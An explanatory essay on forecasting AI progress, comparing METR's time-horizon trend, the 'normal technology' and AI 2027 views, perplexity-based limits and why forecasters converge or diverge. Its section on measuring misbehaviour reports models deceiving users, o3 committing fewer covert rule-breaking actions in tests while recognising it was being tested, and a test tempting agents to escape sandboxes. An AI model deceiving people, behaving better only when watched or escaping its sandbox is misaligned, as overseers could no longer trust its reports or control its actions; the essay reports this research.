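If METR's trend continues and its results carry over fully to real work, then by about May 2028 AI agents would complete half of the software jobs that take a skilled person a year. People who accept this forecast still disagree about its consequences, because it does not cover how quickly organisations would adopt such agents or whether the agents would do what their makers intend.

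### The argument from adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and the spread of those products through society. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan pairs each stage with a suitable kind of measurement.

| Stage | Example | Measurement |
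|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

METR's time horizon belongs in the first row, and the argument is about how long it takes to get from there to the last.

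Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so knowing what the technology can do is a poor guide to its effects. They cite a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to predict what the world would look like in 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

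They add that turning a method into a useful product takes experience outside the laboratory. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without doing any harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how fast each round of driving could expand. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

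Organisations then have to change the way they work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, Vinsel (2026) describes the spread of generative AI as so ordinary that it is "boring even".

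Institutions deliberately adopt AI slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had reason to be cautious. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

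The last premise is that better AI can't remove these limits by redesigning itself, because they lie outside the AI. If all the premises hold, the effects take decades even if the models improve very quickly.

### Adoption inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may hesitate to adopt a sepsis tool while their doctors consult ChatGPT without asking anyone.

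More importantly, the group argues that its forecast hardly depends on hospitals, because the adopters that matter in its scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI and can use new models before customers do. The group expects the resulting speed-up in research to lead to superintelligence, which could then also help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

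Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest advances in AI, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He reasons that a company whose AI matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do to learn from experience, and that this could improve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The project also expects no sudden break, but says the increase could still be very fast.

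METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which supports the claim that AI companies can adopt their own tools quickly. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google also suggest that messy work slows agents down even for the people best placed to use them.

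There is much less evidence that faster AI research would lead to power over the outside world. An AI might discover better training methods without dealing with a factory or a hospital. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it could then run one.

### What the two sides wrote together

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which three *AI 2027* co-authors published in Asterisk that November with Narayanan and Kapoor. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

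They agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agree that the results would not be normal if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case.

All five thought that AI might outscore human experts on every major benchmark of the time by 2027 or 2028. None would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Either outcome would therefore be weak evidence about which group is right.

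| Question | What both accept | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Scores overstate usefulness in real work | Some tests, including RE-Bench and HCAST, are important evidence about AI R&D automation | The tests have poor construct validity, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What if AI automates AI research? | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Probably an explosive rise in ability | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
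| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Alignment is unsolved, and people need controls that work without it | Controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Controls will help to manage the effects of deployment |

The authors don't dispute the scores on RE-Bench and HCAST, the sources of METR's longer tasks, only how much a high score means.

They also agree on several policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They do not agree on a pause, which the AI Futures Project now wants. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

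One of the agreements probably no longer holds. In 2025 the *AI 2027* team still thought, "though only barely", that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

### Why horizons don't measure alignment

A time horizon measures whether an agent can complete the tasks people give it. An agent with a 40-hour horizon could do a week's worth of skilled work finding security holes for a company to repair or hiding one in its software. METR calculates the horizon only from task lengths and success rates, so agents doing either kind of work could have the same horizon.

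Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is hard can both expect the task horizons METR measures to keep growing, so that growth gives neither group a reason to change its view of how hard alignment is.

The trend affects how well-behaved AI needs to be. Suppose agents do a million tasks a day and work against their users in one of every 10,000, causing 100 incidents a day. If the harm in each incident grows in proportion to the agent's horizon, developers have to halve the rate of misbehaviour each time the horizon doubles to keep the total harm constant. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate has to fall tenfold every year. The assumption about harm is crude, because one short action can do enormous damage, but the example shows why people would want a second chart for misbehaviour.

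### Attempts to measure misbehaviour

No trend in AI misbehaviour is as widely accepted as METR's task-horizon trend. The closest candidate comes from automated behaviour audits, which Anthropic reports in the system cards it publishes with new models. One AI plays the user in many invented situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model being tested. Another scores the conversations for traits such as deception or willingness to help with crimes.

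Each card compares a new model with a few older ones. Anthropic has changed the situations and the scoring as its models have changed, so joining the scores from successive cards would not give a reliable trend. METR had a similar problem when it revised its suite, but it could remeasure old models on tasks that humans had been timed on. Misbehaviour has no unit like the hour, so a false claim to have run a test and the theft of a password can each count as one incident.

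Published rates of deception depend heavily on the definition. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on typical ChatGPT conversations, less than half of o3's 4.8%. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. GPT-5 still answered confidently 9% of the time, about a tenth of o3's 86.7%.

Safety tests are harder to trust when models can recognise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

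Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests in much the same way. Their software turned on the full pollution controls when it detected a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

Time-horizon measurements are less vulnerable to this problem. A model that recognises a test of ability can fail on purpose, but it can't fake a working program, so a pass shows that it had the ability unless it cheated or got lucky. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

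In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says he expects current forms of alignment auditing to degrade further as models become more aware of tests and of their own training.

Developers also do much of this testing themselves, and sceptics have little reason to trust a company's judgement of its own product. Zvi mentions a new Anthropic test called Siren, which tempts agents to escape from 26 sandboxes (closed computer environments) to find out what makes escapes more likely. If an outside group ran the same 26 on every new model, the results could be compared over time, but developers might then train their models not to escape from those sandboxes.

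### How governments and companies use the numbers

The International AI Safety Report is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who led its writing, explained an early update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that the length of software and research tasks that the best AI could complete with 50% reliability grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. They specified the kind of task and the success rate, which popular accounts often omit. They also warned that effects on society are harder to evaluate, and that AI succeeded less than 40% of the time on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

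The UK AI Security Institute gives similar caveats about its time horizon on hacking tasks. Both bodies offer time horizons as background for officials, and neither ties a rule to a specific horizon length.

Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 included an early-warning level for models that could do software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Less than a year later, METR's best 50% horizon passed two hours. Anthropic's threshold is now the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that, by then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set a much higher threshold for its most serious level of self-improvement, which requires developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that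 pace for several months.

A speed threshold such as Anthropic's doesn't show who is directing the work, because people with very good tools could cross it without handing over any decisions. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional piece by an OpenAI employee writing for himself, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. But it warns that policymakers may come to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although researchers have done this for years.

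The rule for uncertain cases matters as much as the threshold. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Leaving aside how much of that change AI caused, a company required to act only once it was confident of a doubling could still wait, while one required to act unless it could rule out a doubling would have to act now. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied the stricter rule to biological weapons, adding protections because they could not rule out that their models would help someone build one.

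Anthropic's statements shifted as the measurements approached the threshold. In August it denied having crossed the threshold, and it later acknowledged that it had. In between, a few days before METR's report, an amended filing for its share sale said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition, according to Hyperdimensional.

### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

Pachocki's essay suggests pacing AI by a different number. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and only afterwards train it to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

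log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A score of 0 would mean perfect prediction. The last column below shows each score as the probability that the model typically gave to the right token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms). OpenAI measured its models on its internal code.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
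|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as developing a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

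People who often disagree welcomed OpenAI's publication of perplexity as a measure of intelligence. Zvi quotes Kokotajlo's thanks in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra called perplexity a natural basis for limits, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, published the comparable score for MAI-2. A limit on perplexity would also cover improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss.

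But perplexity does not capture much of what made recent models better. Zvi notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In METR's tests, the task horizon grew 61-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and written reasoning, and Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning does not lower perplexity. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have done little to slow the rise of AI agents.

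The scores are also hard to compare between companies. If one developer's software divides the same text into twice as many tokens, each token may be easier to predict, so the average score can improve without the model being any better. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and dividing it the same way. Suleyman suggests that companies could instead measure prediction error per byte of text, but they would still need a common test set.

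Nobody knows which score is dangerous. The AI researcher and alignment pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Pachocki says nobody has predicted which will appear in the next range either, so the first limit would have to be a guess.

Other proposals rely less on a single score. Zvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five elements for AI legislation. He also reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

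### When decisions depend on a number

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. For example, after the government later told English ambulance services to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, some services' records showed a suspicious cluster of arrivals just under eight minutes.

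When a high score attracts customers, AI developers have reason to train on tasks like those in the test and publish their best result. But if a high score also triggers expensive precautions, they have reason to test less thoroughly or choose a definition that keeps the score below the threshold. A limit on perplexity could lead developers to put more effort into later training, which perplexity doesn't capture. They could also leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would make a model look weaker than it is.

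Going public can also make it harder for an AI company to publish measurements. Anthropic has just done so, and Zvi thinks it may be unable to release its perplexity scores until a legal quiet period ends on 14 December. Investors could ask why such important numbers were missing from the prospectus.

These pressures have largely not affected METR's horizon, perhaps because no law or licence depends on it. If a government required a licence for any model with a horizon above eight hours, lawyers would argue over the measurement choices that METR now makes openly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours by METR's standard method, but 5 hours 20 minutes when Barry used only private tasks and adjusted for noise in the human times. Under such a rule, its developer would have had a strong reason to argue for the second figure, because it would have exempted the model from the licence.

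Keeping test tasks secret and having outsiders run them would limit the distortion, and so would using several measurements with different weaknesses. For example, a company could keep its perplexity above a limit by moving effort from base models to later training, but its time horizon would probably still rise. Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", though he hasn't said which others.

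## Whether shared data bring opposing forecasts together

Limits on AI would be easier to negotiate if each new measurement moved the negotiators' forecasts closer together. Whether it should is partly a mathematical question. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule starts with odds on a claim, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two such forecasters who watch the same stream of data will almost surely come to agree in their predictions for the rest of it. They can start very far apart, provided neither rules out anything the other thinks possible.

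The theorem gives no limit on how long forecasts may take to converge. It also covers only forecasts of further data, so two people could eventually agree about every future point on METR's chart and still disagree about what the chart implies for AI research.

Economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz studied people who are unsure how the evidence relates to the question (*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, 2016). A long record shows how often each kind of observation occurs, but several combinations of facts and interpretations may fit it equally well. Two people who see the same endless data can therefore keep disagreeing, or even disagree more than they did at first. In some cases, a slight difference in how they interpret the evidence is enough to prevent agreement.

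A better-known theorem, by Robert Aumann, implies that rational people can't knowingly disagree. But it assumes that they start from identical beliefs and that their current estimates are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the first assumption particularly problematic, and the camps in the AI debate plainly don't start from identical beliefs.

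### Two camps and one trend

Let H be the claim that AI R&D is mostly automated by 2030, and A the claim that test results carry over to real work. Camp 1 gives H a 50% chance and A an 80% chance. Camp 2 gives H a 5% chance and A a 10% chance. Both camps initially treat H and A as independent.

The camps also agree on how to interpret the next year's test scores. Continued fast growth has a probability of 0.8 if H and A are both true, and 0.2 if A is true and H is false. If A is false, fast growth has a probability of 0.5 whether or not H is true, so the scores provide no evidence about H.

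Growth stays fast through the year. Camp 1 had given this a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 if H is true, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26 if H is false. Its odds on H nearly triple, and its forecast rises from 50% to 74%. Camp 2's two probabilities were 0.53 and 0.47, so its forecast rises only from 5% to 5.6%. Both forecasts rise, but the gap between them widens from 45 percentage points to 68.

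Camp 2 also lowers its estimate of A from 10% to about 5%. Because it thought H very unlikely, it gave fast growth only a 23% chance if the tests carried over, compared with 50% if they didn't. For camp 2, fast growth is therefore evidence that the tests don't carry over. Camp 2 has applied the same rule to the same data as camp 1, although trusting the tests less after an impressive result looks like an excuse to camp 1. Camp 1 gave fast growth a 50% chance whether or not the tests carried over, so its estimate of A stays at 80%.

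The next table repeats the calculation for more years of fast growth, treating each year as independent evidence. The last two columns show what would happen if a study convinced both camps at the start that A is true.

| Years of fast growth | Camp 1 on H | Camp 2 on H | Camp 1, if A is settled | Camp 2, if A is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 74% | 5.6% | 80% | 17% |
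| 2 | 87% | 6.2% | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 7.1% | 98% | 77% |

After three fast years, the gap between the camps reaches 86 points if A is still unsettled. If the study has shown that A is true, the gap falls to 21 points, because each fast year multiplies both camps' odds on H by four. If the study had shown that A is false, camp 1 would have stayed at 50% and camp 2 at 5%, and neither would have had a reason to keep following the trend. Good evidence about carry-over can do more to bring the camps together than another point on the trend.

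Without such a study, camp 2's forecast would still eventually move toward the other camp's, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem suggests. Camp 2 would give H a probability of 41% after ten fast years in a row and 87% after fifteen. Even if results came every six months, fifteen of them would take seven and a half years, and by then everyone would know whether H had come true.

Changing one number removes even this slow convergence. Suppose camp 2 thinks fast growth also has a probability of 0.8 when A is false, because developers train their models so directly for the tests. If growth is then fast in 80% of years, camp 1 becomes almost certain of H, while camp 2 never goes above 5.5%. The camps now disagree about what the evidence indicates, as in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, and no amount of trend data can bring them together.

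### An experiment in persuasion

In April and May 2023, before METR had a time-horizon chart, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring two such camps together. Its forecasting tournament the previous summer had found large disagreements between generalist forecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises the follow-up on AI, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 participants with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed and what would change their minds. The "concerned" group were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

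The concerned group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's public code and data for the project, *adversarial-collab*, include each participant's forecasts conditional on those answers.

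Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

Two hypothetical forecasters show why even a good question closes so little of the gap. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the evaluators will find dangerous abilities, and she would move to 26% if they do and 16% if they don't. Weighted by her own probabilities, those two figures must average 20%, because if she expected to end up lower, she should lower her forecast now. The second forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the chance of the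 finding at 10%, and would move to 0.3% if the evaluators find dangerous abilities and 0.1% if they don't.

The gap between the two forecasters widens to almost 26 points if the evaluators find dangerous abilities and narrows to about 16 if they don't. An onlooker who gives the finding a 25% chance would expect an average gap of 18.4 points, compared with 19.9 now. Even this small reduction depends on the forecasters disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, they would expect the gap to stay the same on average.

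The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened to other species since a more intelligent one arrived. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being.

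The study's later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". In *Why They Disagree* (2025), outside researchers who analysed arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast write more bluntly that the collaboration took months and "still yielded little convergence". They think, as the collaboration also suggested, that people disagree less about morals than about cause and effect, what will happen, and what intelligence and control are.

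Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on their own disputes seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. But scientists can often run an experiment together and see the result, while the AI collaborators could only forecast what they would think in 2030. The AI project also involved only 22 people over two months, so it is a small test of what years of data might do.

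### Similar numbers for 2026, different dates afterwards

By 2026 forecasters could use the same measurement, the time horizon, to predict AI progress. In a survey that year by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar predictions for the time horizon at the end of 2026. But when asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037.

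The agreement on 2026 probably means little, because a forecast for a few months ahead can hardly differ much from the latest published figure. The later dates imply quite different rates of growth. Suppose, for illustration, that all three groups expected an 80% horizon of two hours at the end of 2026 and of eight hours, two doublings later, by the middle of their chosen year. The superforecasters would then be assuming a doubling every nine months, the experts every 21 months and the public every 63 months.

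The groups all expected about the same result for the end of 2026, so by the reasoning about cruxes, that result was unlikely to bring them together. They would have learned more from a question about how fast horizons would grow in 2027.

All three dates may already be too late, at least for METR's tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours would usually correspond to an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. Even if the gap between the two horizons were as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would be a little under four hours, and at METR's latest reported pace it would pass eight hours in 2027. The experts and superforecasters disagreed by two years, but both groups may have predicted dates that are too late.

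### Ajeya Cotra's horizon and her 10%

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case the recent pace was faster.

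By March, Cotra had joined METR's staff and considered the forecast much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she guesses that the horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can measure it. She was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks, though she didn't take its estimated 12-hour horizon literally. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

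Cotra's other reason was that very long tasks are easier to divide among workers. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project splits more easily, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time. If so, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that written instructions don't convey.

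A colleague suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to do it, because beyond about 20 hours, team times and solo times could start to differ widely. On that view, horizons measured in one person's hours might soon grow superexponentially even if AI improved no faster than before.

Cotra's forecast for the horizon had more than quadrupled, but her forecast for AI research stayed the same. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she wrote that 10% seemed about right again. She still thought research judgement and creativity were obstacles, and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than by December. But she no longer saw "any solid trend" that could rule it out.

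The horizon forecast may have been too high. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra is the 80th percentile of her January range, and measured in doublings it is closer to her old median than to 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks and companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, ignoring Opus 4.6 and keeping the January forecast would so far have been at least as accurate as revising it.

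### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier, which is some evidence that it isn't just collecting reasons for alarm. The delay at the end of 2025 came largely from a new forecasting model, though, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons for moving their dates earlier in April 2026. These included switching to METR's revised task suite, adding newly tested AI models, and shortening their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

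The fourth reason was a change in interpretation. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Opus 4.6 impressed him and he reduced this to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. That is about a third of the year and a half by which his date moved.

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier, although they felt more confident in their methods. Three months later, they moved the dates much further in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They used METR's estimates to calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2 that would remain without AI. They estimated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

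The group had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of those it had published in August, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher among them was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
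|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a model that had given a probability of under 4% to what happened. The few simulated futures that match the present may do so for the wrong reasons. The group looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions in a post it published within a week of METR's. It noted that the date moved later when the simulated futures also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

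How far a forecaster should move also depends on how often METR would report such a speed-up by mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up a 4% chance in advance and thinks METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report it 20% of the time when it wasn't real, the forecaster should rise only to 14% after seeing the report. If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the forecaster should rise to 63%. The AI Futures Project had other evidence too, but its confidence makes most sense for someone who thinks METR very rarely makes this mistake.

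A reader from another camp has reasons to assume a higher error rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of the assessment turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and says its new rules would now require that person to step aside. It also says that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, though it acknowledged in May that some have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. These ties don't show which direction a bias would take. More importantly, METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic removed "had multiple plausible interpretations", and even the few people who saw all the data were unsure how to interpret it.

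### Who moved after METR's assessment

Some of the people who moved most had made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. Greenblatt, for example, had revised in the opposite direction the year before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before "but not much faster". In November 2026 METR's assessment surprised him, this time because progress had been faster than he thought.

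Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) revised his forecast only slightly because he had already believed what the companies said about their own pace. He thinks people who made large revisions were right to do so but should have made them earlier.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, March 2026 | Longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | AI research fully automated by the end of 2026 | 10% | About 10% |
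| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |

The last two rows show forecasts converging. Kokotajlo and Lifland had been a year or more apart, and both now expect the same milestone in 2027. They had long agreed that AI which speeds up AI research will lead to much more capable AI, and they differed mainly on when. METR's assessment was directly relevant to the timing. The group had responded only slightly to the summer's evidence, but evidence about the step the group was unsure of moved Lifland's median by about three years.

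Nearly everyone in the circle the table covers already accepted that step. Tadepalli, who began as a doubter, was an exception, and Mother Jones reports that some observers who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds. Mother Jones also calls AI safety a small world and mentions that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member whose warnings were among the starkest that month. When people who read the same report and talk to one another all revise in the same week, their revisions count as far fewer independent judgements than the number of people revising.

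People who read the evidence differently mostly kept their views, and they had new data of their own to cite. OpenAI published more detailed figures than Anthropic had allowed METR to publish. On a measure similar to METR's main public one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, according to Mother Jones. Writing after both reports, Naam urged forecasters to become "AI empiricists" and called on Anthropic to publish data as good as OpenAI's. He credits the forecasters with predictions that were often "stunningly accurate", but he thinks data from real work should now count for more than test scores. This dispute is about A in the worked example, and Naam is asking for better evidence on it.

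Marcus responded to METR's May chart much as camp 2 would. He agreed that Claude Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models. But he attributed much of the recent progress to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their work, and saw this as support for his long-held view that language models need such additions. Others treated the same result as evidence of rapid progress towards superintelligence. He may be right about the cause. METR tests models together with their tools, so a horizon can't show how much each contributes.

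The distance between the most alarmed forecasters and these critics has therefore probably grown since the summer, mostly because one side moved. That impression may partly come from what each side publishes. The AI Futures Project publishes medians and percentages every few months, so anyone can see when it changes a forecast or gets one wrong. Readers could likewise check Greenblatt's predicted speed-up against METR's estimate. Marcus said in May that there was no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence, but he gave no date or probability by which to check that claim.
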